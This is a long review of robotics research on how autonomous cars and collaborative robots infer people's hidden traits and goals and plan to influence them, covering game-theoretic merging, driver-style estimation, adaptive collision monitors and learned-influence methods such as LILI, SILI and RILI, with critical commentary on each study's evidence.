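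A purely selfish driver has α = 0°, a prosocial one about 45° and an altruistic one about 90°. A competitive driver, at about −45°, gains from the other driver's loss. Suppose that letting a car in lowers the driver's own reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3. The driver yields if 3 sin α is greater than cos α, which happens above about 18°. Prosocial and selfish drivers both maximise their own utility, but only the prosocial one makes room.

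The car estimates α by predicting the other driver's path at several angles and comparing each prediction with what the driver does. The researchers tested this on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101, measuring error relative to a model that ignored interaction. Modelling the merge as a game between selfish drivers reduced the error from 1 to 0.947. Using the best fixed angle for each merge reduced it to 0.821, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it to 0.753. Most of the improvement came from estimating how selfish the drivers were, and about a fifth came from treating the merge as a game.

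An angle that changes during a merge is hard to interpret as a personality trait. In one recorded merge, the estimate for the second driver was selfish at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when the driver dropped back to make a gap, and selfish again after the merge. These estimates describe the driver's behaviour well, but "became prosocial" may mean little more than "slowed down". The estimate is also unreliable when cars barely affect each other. In a simulated merge with an altruistic driver, it was poor until the cars began to interact and drifted away from the true angle afterwards.

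The 25% reduction is in prediction error, and the recordings contained no autonomous car, so they can't show that one would have influenced these drivers successfully. Schwarting and colleagues tested planning only in simulation, where an autonomous car turning left across traffic waited for two selfish drivers to pass and turned when a third, altruistic driver slowed down.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car instead probes a driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection, to learn their driving style.

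### Drivers who can't see the plan

Sadigh gives the simulated driver the car's whole plan, arguing that people can extrapolate what a car will do over a short horizon. Over a longer horizon, the assumption can be dangerous. Suppose a merge takes three seconds and the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A driver who knows the plan brakes at once and drops back 9 metres by the end of the merge. A driver who notices only after a second drops back 4 metres, which is less than the length of many cars.

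Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the known plan with a multi-step game. At each step, the driver sees the current state and the car's current action, then responds, perhaps noisily. Both sides can adjust during the merge. Solving this game with realistic vehicle physics would take too long, so they split the problem in two.

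A strategic planner plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified description of the two cars. In one version, it tracks only the gap between the cars, the robot car's sideways position and their relative speed, on a grid of about 74,000 states. The planner works backwards from the final step to calculate the expected future reward from each state, and stores the results in a look-up table. A tactical planner then uses detailed physics to plan the next half-second, and adds the table's value for the state in which its plan ends. This lets the half-second plan account for a merge that will take several seconds.

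The researchers compared the two-level planner with the tactical planner alone, using simulated drivers on a two-lane highway. In a hard merge, where the robot car started behind the driver in the other lane, the tactical planner overtook but never merged, while the two-level planner did both. When both cars started in the same lane, the tactical planner sped up and then fell back. One version of the two-level planner changed lanes and overtook. A more detailed version first drove up close behind, predicting that the driver would move over, and would change lanes only if the driver did not. Tailgating was a sensible way to earn reward because the reward included a target speed slightly above the driver's and favoured being in front.

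Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres, but it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, it had to brake abruptly, because at every step it predicted that the driver would speed up out of its way. The researchers attribute the planner's behaviour to its assumption that drivers know the plan. That explanation fits the braking well, but the failure to overtake may also be due to the short horizon. Two seconds is still much shorter than five, and a longer version was too slow to test.

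Fisac and colleagues also found a problem with the gradient through the driver's response. Their tactical planner normally left this gradient out and updated the two cars' short plans in turn. When they included it, the car tried to merge before it had passed the driver, and crashed. In other situations, including it made no difference. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes such planners' actions as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer, but these crashes show that more assertive actions can also be less safe. Fisac and colleagues attribute the crashes to treating the driver as a pure follower. The driver's lack of foresight may not fully explain them, because the simulated driver could predict the car's next half-second, which was as far as the tactical planner looked.

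The two-level planner could also account for uncertainty in its model. The car overtook when β was 1 in the strategic game and stayed behind when β was below 0.3. All these results come from individual simulated cases with one other driver. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

Another response is to make the robot easier to anticipate. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) studies repeated leader-follower games in which the follower has to infer the leader's strategy. The leader may then do better with a strategy that is easier to infer, even if that strategy would do worse against a follower who already knew it. In the paper's user study, people drove up to a T-intersection in a simulator and had to judge whether an autonomous car would stop for them.

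### Changing who leads

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) uses a game in which the follower picks the action with the best worst-case outcome, given what the leader might do. In the invented merge, the worst outcome for a driver who holds speed is that the car merges anyway, so a cautious driver yields without knowing what the car intends. The leader plans its actions assuming that the other driver is cautious in this way.

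That model also lets roles change during the interaction, and both drivers can take the same role. If both act as leaders, each expects the other to back down, which is how many near misses happen. If both act as followers, each makes way for the other, a familiar situation at four-way stops. A planner with fixed leader and follower roles can't represent either case.

Research on teams has moved in the same direction. *Influencing Human Robot Teams* observes that people in successful human teams take, give up and share leadership as the task changes. Its framework learns to predict who is leading and who is following, and uses those predictions to plan the robots' actions.

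Fixed roles are still in use. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a yes-or-no input specifies whether the controller's own car leads. The controller also assumes that a follower with several equally good responses will choose the one that is best for the leader. This assumption is optimistic when the controller's car leads, because a driver who is indifferent between braking and holding speed might do either.

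### Checking the model during the interaction

People are sometimes distracted, sometimes lead when the car expects them to follow, and sometimes want things that the car's reward model leaves out. To account for this, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, have the car keep checking how well its game-theoretic model describes the human driver.

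The car keeps a belief about whether the driver is leading or following and about their β, which can be 0.1, 1 or 20. A following driver responds to the car's plan, while a leading driver acts on the expectation that the car will respond to them. The car solves both games, compares the predictions with what the driver did and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. A low β here means that the game predicts this driver badly, whatever the reason.

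Suppose a following driver gets 1 more unit of reward from yielding than from holding speed, and the car initially assigns equal probability to the three values of β. It predicts a 75% chance that the driver will yield. If the driver holds speed once, β = 20 becomes almost impossible, the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 64%, and the predicted chance of yielding next time falls to 60%. But holding speed may be what a *leading* driver with a high β would do. The car needs to infer role and reliability together, because a determined leader will predictably keep going, while a distracted follower's next action is hard to predict.

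Tian and colleagues use this belief in a safety monitor, which overrides the planner when a collision might become unavoidable. A traditional monitor guards against everything the driver could physically do. Theirs ignores driver behaviour that the belief makes very unlikely, and widens the range again if the driver stops fitting the game. They simulated 20 interactions for each kind of driver in a roundabout and on a highway:

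| Simulated driver | Override rate in roundabout, traditional → adaptive | Override rate on highway, traditional → adaptive | Gain in the car's reward, roundabout and highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game rationally | 23.3 → 4.7 | 28.3 → 9.2 | 28% and 24% |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 → 7.3 | 43.2 → 17.4 | 18% and 15% |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 → 41.7 | 64.8 → 62.3 | about 0% |

The adaptive monitor intervened much less than the traditional one with drivers who fitted the model, and almost as often with drivers who didn't. No cars collided in the 20 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

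The researchers then removed each part in turn. A monitor that inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game's predictions had a 25% collision rate with drivers who ignored the car. A monitor that tracked its confidence but assumed that people never react to the car avoided collisions, but its override rate with rational drivers in the roundabout was 24.7, no better than the traditional monitor's.

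They also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the traditional one did, but real drivers still broke its limits. In a replay, neither car can react to the monitor, so this test measures how cautious the monitor is, not how well it prevents crashes.

This answers part of the objection that people don't play the game. The monitor can catch a bad prediction before it causes a crash, but in these experiments the planner still assumed that the driver was a follower with a fixed β, so it could keep proposing merges that the monitor had to stop. The car also relied on reward weights learned in advance from other people's driving. If those weights are wrong for a particular driver, the estimated β falls just as it would if the driver were distracted, so the car becomes more cautious without learning what the driver wants.

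## How does a robot plan when a person's traits or goals are hidden?

When a driver is hard to predict, a car can hang back, as it does under the safety monitor of Tian and colleagues, or it can try to infer the driver's type. To do this, it needs a list of possible types, a model of how each type behaves, and a *prior*, which is the car's belief about the driver's type before the driver acts. The car then updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each action the driver takes, and how much it learns depends partly on its own actions.

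In the earlier invented merge, the car scores 3 if it merges and the driver yields, −10 if it merges and the driver doesn't, and 0 if it waits. If attentive drivers yield to a merge 95% of the time and distracted drivers 30%, and the car assigns the two types equal probability, merging scores −1.9 on average, so the car should wait.

But suppose the car can first nudge towards the line, for a penalty of 0.2. Attentive drivers ease off at a nudge 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20%. If the driver eases off, the car's estimated probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82%, and merging becomes worth 0.81. If the driver doesn't, the probability falls to 11% and the car waits. Nudging first is worth 0.25 overall. This is better than waiting only because the driver's reaction can change the car's decision.

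An exact solution of the full POMDP would include such nudges whenever they were worthwhile. Exact solutions are rarely feasible, and a common approximation, QMDP, leaves the nudges out because it plans as if everything hidden will be revealed after the next step. A car using QMDP plans as if it will learn the driver's type without nudging, so it has no reason to accept a loss of 0.2 for a nudge. If the driver reveals nothing about their type while the car stays in its lane, the car keeps waiting without learning it.

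### Rewarding the car for what it learns

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used an objective like the one Dragan describes, which rewards the car for becoming less uncertain about the driver. At each step the car earns

H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · (task reward),

where b is the car's belief about the driver's type and λ here weights the task instead of the information. H is the entropy of the belief, −Σ b(type) · log b(type). It is zero when the car is certain and largest when every type is equally likely. In the invented example, a nudge lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.418 on average, so it earns 0.275.

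The car would receive that 0.275 even if it had no need to change lanes, because entropy doesn't measure whether the knowledge is useful. The task reward has to limit the probing and also keep the car from hitting anyone. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment and list the trade-off as unsolved. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) studies the extreme case, an observer whose only objective is to recognise someone's goal.

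To find good probes, the planner uses the best-response model from the same group's merging work to compute how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each respond to every candidate plan. It favours plans that make the two responses differ more. The two driver types differ only in their reward functions. The researchers learned one reward function from demonstrations, then lowered its weight on avoiding collisions to represent distraction. This is an odd way to model distraction, because it assumes the driver knows the car's whole plan but cares less about crashing, whereas a real driver looking at a phone may not have noticed the car at all.

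Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The probing car nudged into the driver's lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. A passive car had no reward for information and updated its belief from whatever happened.

When the driver was attentive, the probing car gave "attentive" a higher probability than the passive car did, and when the driver was distracted, it gave a lower one (p < 0.0001 for both). Averaged over both cars, the probability of "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The probing car also used what it learned to adjust its driving. With distracted drivers, it moved back into its own lane and braked less sharply, and at the intersection it stopped or even backed up to make room.

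These results show that the car learned more about the driver by probing than by not probing, but a simple scripted nudge might have worked as well as an optimised one. The passive car mostly kept out of the driver's way, so it had little to learn from. The study measured the accuracy of the car's belief about the driver, not whether the car then merged sooner or more safely.

Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept probing, and they point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response. Their model assumes that a driver's type is fixed, so the car would treat the driver as having been aggressive all along.

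### Willingness to adapt as the hidden variable

Attentiveness affects how a driver reacts, but a robot trying to change a person's plan needs to estimate, more specifically, how readily that person will go along with the change. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues made this readiness the hidden variable in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*.

In one example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. The team does better if HERB faces the door, because its sensor then has a clear view of the way out. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

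In their *Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model*, described earlier, people remember only the last k steps. The person follows one of a few *modes*, in this case turning the table clockwise or anticlockwise. If the robot has mostly followed a different mode over those k steps, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. Here α is the person's *adaptability*, not the angle α that measured selfishness.

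The robot assigns a probability to each of five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), where α is the chance that the person switches to the robot's mode after a disagreement. If all five values start out equally likely, the robot expects a 50% chance of a switch. If the person then keeps their own mode after a disagreement, the probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the expected chance of a switch drops to 25%. After a second refusal, it drops to 17%.

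The robot can observe the table's angle and both partners' recent modes, which is everything it needs except α. The problem is therefore a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP), whose state has an observed part and a hidden part. With 734 observable states and five values of α, it has 3,670 states in all, few enough for a standard solver to find a nearly optimal policy.

The reward contains no bonus for information. The robot can learn about α only by disagreeing with the person, because agreement leaves its belief about α unchanged, and the solver computes when a disagreement is worth the delay. In the experiments, the robot always began by pushing for the better goal and gave way once it was confident that the person wouldn't. In a task with several stages, the best policy might have the robot disagree with someone who was already doing the right thing, if disagreeing lost little reward at that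 stage and what the robot learned about α would be useful later.

The length of the person's assumed memory, k, affected how the model interpreted their behaviour. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers set k = 1. Person and robot sometimes switched modes at the same moment, as two pedestrians do when they sidestep the same way. The person then returned to their original mode, which the robot had just adopted, and the one-step model wrongly inferred that they were following the robot. This happened in 23% of cases. With k = 3, the model correctly classified the same behaviour as stubbornness.

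### Do people adapt, and do they still trust the robot?

The main study had 69 online participants, who chose rotations by clicking buttons and watched videos of the result. All of them initially preferred the worse goal. One group worked with the adaptive robot and another with a fixed robot that always pushed for the better goal. A third group used cross-training, in which the person and robot swap roles so that the robot can learn what the person prefers.

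With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up at the better goal, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone reached it with the fixed robot, since the table wouldn't turn otherwise. The method made teams "more efficient" in the sense that more of them reached the better goal, which doesn't mean they finished sooner.

Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). They rated it no less trustworthy than the cross-trained robot, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. Satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the adaptive and fixed robots. Some participants who had wanted their own way complained that the fixed robot was "incapable of adapting to my efforts".

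Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, tested whether adaptability lasts. They had 43 people carry the table four times, and reset the robot's belief halfway through. People who trusted the robot more at the start, and those with less confidence in themselves, were more likely to adapt. Trust also rose among the people who had refused to adapt. The researchers expected this to persuade some of them, but only 13% changed their minds in the second half. This group had also become more confident, since their own way had worked.

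In the next study, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, where each could move left or right. Of those who had not adapted to the robot in the first task, 79% did not adapt in the second, while only half of those who had adapted did so again. Behaviour in the first task correctly predicted behaviour in the second 62.5% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss.

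The participants' explanations suggest why. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." When a robot gives way to stubborn people, they learn that stubbornness works. The α it measures therefore depends partly on their beliefs about the robot, a dependence that a model with a fixed α can't represent.

When a robot and a person carry a table together, the robot also has a built-in reason to compromise, because the table won't move unless they agree. But when someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, only the arm moves things, so a planner that counted only task success would ignore the joystick. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) therefore added a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the arm appeared to pursue a different goal from the person's. The better of two bottles was worth 11 and the other 10. That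 one-point difference offsets the penalty for about three steps of disagreement, so how much the robot defers to a stubborn user depends heavily on these settings.

The person's goal is also hidden here, since pushing the joystick forward could mean either bottle. The robot keeps a joint belief about the goal and α. In simulation, some users who never adapted still ended up with the robot's bottle, because they steered straight ahead at first and the arm had almost reached it by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn.

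The researchers tested the arm with 51 people. Each person chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. By the last of three trials, 9 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot had switched to its bottle. Only 2 of the 17 people with a compliant robot changed goals at any point. The two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, so nothing showed people that the robot's choice was better, and those who switched were going along with the robot.

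Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than the fixed robot, which always went for its own bottle (p = 0.010), and their trust in the adaptive robot did not differ significantly from trust in the compliant one. Nikolaidis reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust across table-carrying, hallway and joystick tasks. The joystick study is weaker evidence for this pattern than it appears. The researchers describe warning people in the adaptive and compliant groups that the robot had "a mind of its own", but mention no such warning for the fixed group, so surprise may explain some of the distrust. With so few people in each group, the lack of a significant difference between the adaptive and compliant groups is also weak evidence that their trust was equal.

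### Steering people to where their goals diverge

A robot may have to consider only two types of driver, but dozens of dishes that a cook could be making. Many of those dishes start with the same steps, so watching the cook fetch a tomato doesn't reveal much. Ghose and colleagues have the robot look for *Critical Decision Points*, states where people with different goals would do different things next.

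Their robot starts with a *policy bank* for each goal, a collection of ways in which someone might pursue it. Averaging over the bank for goal i gives π_i(a | s, h), the probability that a person with that goal takes action a in state s after history h. The disagreement at that state is

M(s, h) = Σ D(π_i, π_j),

where the sum runs over every pair of goals and D is a symmetric distance between two probability distributions. One option is total variation, which is 0 when two distributions agree and 1 when they have no action in common. A state is a Critical Decision Point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. If four goals call for four different actions, all six pairs differ and M = 6. If all four call for the same action, M = 0.

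The measure counts every pair of goals equally, whatever the robot already believes. Suppose the robot has ruled out all but the first two of four goals. A state where those two call for the same action, but the other two each call for a different one, scores 5. A state that separates the second goal from the other three scores only 3, although it would reveal which of the two remaining goals is the true one. Ghose and colleagues consider it an advantage that the measure ignores the robot's belief, because a planner guided by its own uncertainty may spend time on states that don't reveal the true goal. Their planners still use the belief when they score possible futures.

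In the cooking task, a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. The planner looks four moves ahead. It favours actions that would be useful for many recipes, and sequences of moves in which the person's actions would change the robot's belief about the recipe. No action can be repeated, so once the robot has done widely useful things like fetching the spoon and the water, the person has to do something more specific. Putting kale in the bowl for a salad or in the pan for a stew, for example, gives the robot a better idea of the recipe.

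A perfectly coordinated pair would take 18.7 steps on average. The researchers compared four planners with simulated cooks:

| Planner | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical Decision Points, with history | 0.70 |
| Information gathering, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical Decision Points, without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which infers goals but doesn't steer people towards decision points | 11.0 |

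Without the history of past actions, seeking out decision points did worse than plain information gathering (third row), so much of the improvement seems to come from the history. A robot that ignores it can fetch a glass and then salt, which no recipe in the set combines. The planner also did worse when its score left out either the preference for useful actions or the preference for revealing ones. In two trials with a real robot arm and a researcher as the cook, the full method took one and three extra steps, while the others took seven to ten.

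The second test was hide-and-seek, where the person has a strong reason to conceal their goal. The seeker can't rely on a full history, because it often loses sight of the hider, so it computes the decision points on the map in advance. It then shows itself to make the hider flee towards a decision point, and drops out of view to watch which way the hider goes next.

This seeker caught simulated hiders faster on all four maps than seekers that explored at random or simply closed in. In a real room, with a researcher driving the hider, it took 27 time steps on average, 24 fewer than closing in and 39 fewer than exploring at random. But time to capture only indirectly measures how well the robot inferred the goal. The seeker that closed in kept triggering evasive manoeuvres, so staying out of sight may account for some of the difference.

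Neither test used outside participants. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and followed recipes that the robot also had, which is the situation the method was designed for. Real cooks might not run out of general things to do as readily, because they might wash up or wait.

### A hidden state that the robot can change

In the experiments so far, the hidden trait or goal stays fixed while the robot learns about it. In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead model a hidden state that the robot's behaviour can raise or lower, namely a person's willingness to help others, which has four levels.

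The researchers used an online game in which a person and a robot each collect tokens and occasionally get stuck in a room until the other lets them out. When the person is stuck, the robot can help or keep collecting. When the robot is stuck, it can flash its room to attract attention or stay quiet, and it finds out whether the person will help only after it has chosen. The researchers used games played by 540 people to estimate how each robot action moves people between levels. The odds of a person helping were about ten times as high when the robot helped people as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 5 to 21). Flashing had no significant effect.

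The researchers then solved a POMDP that rewarded higher levels of willingness and penalised the robot for helping and signalling. They tested the resulting policy against four simpler ones with 100 new people, over nine rounds each. Teams collected significantly more tokens with this policy than with three of the simpler ones, including one that returned favours.

The fourth was a robot that always helped and always signalled, and it did about as well. The two differed by 0.03 tokens per round, and the difference in how often people helped wasn't significant (p = 0.29). If helping is nearly always worthwhile, a robot gains little from working out whom to help. Zahedi and colleagues point out that their policy took fewer penalised actions, but the benefit of that depends on penalties they set themselves.

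### What the methods take for granted

Active information gathering, the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model and Critical Decision Points all start from a hand-written list of possible traits or goals: two kinds of driver, five levels of adaptability and 30 recipes, respectively. Each method also needs a known behaviour for every entry and assumes that the trait or goal doesn't change during the task. People carrying tables could change modes, but the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model kept their adaptability fixed. Zahedi and colleagues are a partial exception because they learned the behaviours from data and let the state change, but they still had to choose the number of levels, which they named afterwards.

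The easiest assumption to drop is that a person's goals are fixed. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that tracks several subsets of a person's past actions, any of which might still be relevant. If none of these subsets fits a known goal any longer, the robot infers that the person has switched goals. For example, someone who seemed to be making a smoothie might put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender because they now want a parfait.

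The researchers simulated cooks who switched once from one recipe to another, across 870 pairs of recipes. The robot settled on the new recipe sooner than robots using the information-gathering method or an earlier version of Critical Decision Points, which both often missed the change. It still needed a complete list of recipes and a bank of ways to make them.

Planning is harder when a person fits none of the robot's listed types, because Bayes' rule can only divide probability among those types. Suppose the merging car meets a driver who eases off at 70% of nudges, between the attentive type's 90% and the distracted type's 20%. If the driver eases off at seven of the first ten nudges, the car assigns a 98.6% probability to the attentive type and calculates an expected value of 2.2 for merging. If this driver also yields to 70% of merges, the true expected value is −0.9. Further nudges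 will usually raise the probability that the car mistakenly assigns to the attentive type.

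## How does a robot learn to influence without knowing what a person wants?

Some researchers give the car only its own reward, without a list of driver types or a reward function for the driver. The car learns from experience which of its actions lead drivers to behave in ways that increase that reward.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proposes one such method, called Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI). It assumes the robot meets the same partner many times, and that the partner follows a single latent strategy z, such as letting cars in, throughout each interaction. Between interactions, z can change depending on its previous value and what happened in the last interaction. The robot never observes z and records only the states it saw, the actions it took and the rewards it received.

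LILI trains three neural networks on these records:

- The *encoder* takes the record of the last interaction and outputs eight numbers, which are its prediction of z for the next one.
- The *decoder* takes those eight numbers, plus a state and an action from the next interaction, and predicts the state and reward that followed.
- The *policy* takes the current state and the eight numbers and chooses an action.

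Nobody tells the encoder what the partner's strategy really was. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to maximise

Σ log p(next state, reward | state, action, previous interaction).

Suppose a driver blocks the autonomous car on the morning after a sharp merge and lets it in on the morning after a gentle one. The decoder can predict the car's reward only if the eight numbers differ between those two mornings, so the encoder learns to distinguish them without having to represent why the driver blocks the car.

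The policy learns by trial and error to maximise reward over all interactions:

Σᵢ γⁱ · E[reward in interaction i],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later interactions count. This sum is what makes influence worthwhile. Suppose that on mornings when the driver lets cars in, a sharp merge earns the car 3 and a gentle one earns 2. After a sharp merge, the driver blocks the car the next morning, which earns it 0, and then relents. A car that maximises each morning's reward separately will merge sharply and average 1.5. A car that always merges gently earns 2 every morning, and the long-run objective prefers this whenever γ is above 0.5.

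### Air hockey with a robot and a person

Xie and colleagues compared LILI with a version that maximises reward only within the current interaction. In one simulation, a robot chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved one way if the robot finished inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. The single-interaction version learned to reach the target accurately wherever the target moved. LILI learned to stop short of the target or go past it, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point and made it easier to reach.

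The main experiment was a game of air hockey between two robot arms. A scripted striker shot left, middle or right, always aiming away from where the blocker had finished last time. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no model of the striker, stopped 44% of the last 100 shots by specialising in one side, while LILI stopped 91%.

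The blocker earned double for stopping a shot on the left. Against the short-sighted version, the striker spread its shots evenly, but against full LILI it shot left 41% of the time. The striker never shot in the same direction twice in a row, so no blocker could have made it shoot left more than 50% of the time. LILI achieved almost half of the possible increase over an even spread, and its average reward was 1.15 instead of 1.0.

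The researchers had planned to test full LILI against people but found its policy too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's aim was slightly off. They instead tested the short-sighted version, which anticipates an opponent without trying to influence them, against one expert who, according to Stanford AI Lab, followed the same aiming pattern as the robot striker. It stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for soft actor-critic. The experiments show LILI influencing only a scripted robot, not a person.

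### Rewarding the robot for a partner who stays the same

LILI has to learn how the partner moves between strategies and how to respond to each one. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, make this easier by rewarding the robot when the partner's strategy doesn't change. Their method, SILI, maximises

(1 − w) · (task reward) − w · d(z now, z last time),

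where d is a distance between the two predicted strategies and w is a weight that the designer chooses.

In the driving simulation used to test SILI, a fast robot car repeatedly tries to pass a slower car. If the robot car moves to the left lane early enough, the other driver keeps right next time. Otherwise, the driver cuts into whichever lane the robot car last used to pass. SILI learned to pass early on the left, and it was the only method in the comparison that learned to avoid every collision.

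In another simulation, a speaker told the robot which goal to go to, using a code that changed at random unless the robot passed close to the speaker. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 interactions. It then outperformed even a robot that could see the current code, because that robot still had to learn what each new code meant. The researchers helped SILI by telling it whenever the code changed.

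Stabilising isn't always possible. The air-hockey striker changes direction after every shot, so SILI cannot keep its strategy constant. A stable strategy can also be bad for the robot, as when a driver never lets anyone in, so the objective must still include the task reward. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising does not reduce task performance in the long run if the partner's stable strategy is at least as good for the robot as any other. They tested SILI only in simulation.

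They also found that measuring distance between continuous values of z often gave a noisy reward, and that sorting strategies into discrete clusters worked better. One likely reason is that training doesn't fix the scale of z. If the encoder doubled every value of z and the decoder halved the weights it applies to them, the predictions would stay the same but the distances would double.

### Partners who respond by different rules

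LILI and SILI each learn a single rule for how a partner's strategy changes in response to the robot, but real drivers differ in how they respond. After the same sharp merge, one might hang back the next morning while another might close the gap.

*RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) gives the encoder several past interactions instead of one, so that it can infer which rule the current partner is following. When a new partner arrives, the robot keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then chooses the movement with the highest predicted reward from those it learned with earlier partners. A robot that has learned to push blocks across a table doesn't have to relearn pushing for each person.

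In a test with 18 people, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and the person stacked them into a tower. The person didn't know which tower the robot wanted. Over the last five of 35 towers, RILI earned significantly more reward than SILI (p < 0.001). SILI often left all the blocks at about the same distance, so people had no reason to stack them in a particular order.

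The participants weren't entirely free to respond as they liked. The researchers worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told people to build from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The robot had trained with simulated partners who followed the first two rules but not the third. The study shows that a robot can discover a rule someone has been asked to follow and use it to get its target tower, but it is weaker evidence of how people respond when nobody gives them a rule.

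Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, developed RILI further by splitting the encoder in two. One part infers the strategy z from a single interaction, and the other infers the response rule φ from a series of strategies. A third network combines them to predict the next strategy:

next z = F(φ, current z, last interaction).

The policy also receives a measure of how uncertain these predictions are, so the robot can choose a safe compromise when it can't tell what the person will do.

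In the first study, 22 people played a virtual game of tag by choosing where to hide on a circle. The robot started with no training and played 15,000 rounds with each method, or about 680 per person. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. The robot began each round in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often with RILI than with LILI. This is more direct evidence of influence than the catch rate, because a robot could also catch people just by predicting where they would hide.

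In the second study, the robot trained on 10,000 interactions with simulated people and then tried to pick the same coloured block as each of 11 real participants. In 30 rounds with each method, RILI matched the person's choice more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 participants. LILI reached for the middle block 87% of the time, a safe choice when any block seems equally likely. Two cooperative participants copied the robot's last choice and ended up choosing the middle block, so even a robot that predicted people badly could change what they did.

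The p-values in these studies overstate the evidence. The test for the first tower experiment bases its degrees of freedom on 90 separate towers instead of 18 people, and the test statistic for tag is larger than 22 pairs of scores could produce. Repeated rounds with one person aren't independent, so the results are stronger evidence about these participants than about people in general.

Parekh and Losey also bound how badly RILI could perform with new partners drawn from the same population as its training partners. The general theorem they adapt is loose for small samples. With 40 partners and 95% confidence, its upper limit on the true average cost is at least 0.26 above the measured average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

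RILI allows φ to differ between people and to change over time, but treats those changes as random. The robot can detect that a driver has started responding differently, but it doesn't plan for the possibility that its own merging caused the change. This limitation is central to Sagheb and colleagues' case for a broader framework.

### Learning from recordings of people

A robot that learns by trial and error needs people to practise with, but a car can't try thousands of risky merges around commuters. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) avoid this problem in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training an agent entirely on recordings of people interacting with each other.

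Their method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. In simplified form, the update is

Q(s, a) = reward + γ · max Q(next state, next action).

This lets the agent join pieces of different recordings. Suppose in some recordings a car drifts over the line by accident, the driver behind leaves a gap, and the car drifts back. In others, a gap is already there and the car merges, earning a reward of 3. No recorded car opened a gap and then used it. But if drivers left a gap after 60% of drifts, and γ is 0.9, drifting is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.62. If staying in the lane is worth less, the agent learns to drift on purpose.

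The agent can't try an action to check its value, so if it overestimated an action nobody took, the error would go uncorrected. Hong and colleagues use *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. This method doesn't correct for hidden causes. If people in the recordings drifted mainly when the driver behind was already hanging back for some unrecorded reason, the estimate of 60% would be too high for a deliberate drift. Baldo and colleagues' corridor robot had a similar problem with suitcases.

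The researchers tested the method in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. They recorded 20 games of 1,200 time steps under the normal rules. In five more, one player earned a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters, and the other player didn't know about it. The researchers then changed the scoring so that in one kitchen, soup counted double if the human delivered it, and in another, it counted double if it contained only tomatoes.

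Ten people played with the trained agents, with 30 games of 400 steps each for every combination of kitchen and method. The agent trained by offline reinforcement learning scored higher on average than one that imitated all the recorded players, one that imitated only the ten highest-scoring recordings, and one that had trained with simulated partners. This held under both the normal scoring and the new rules.

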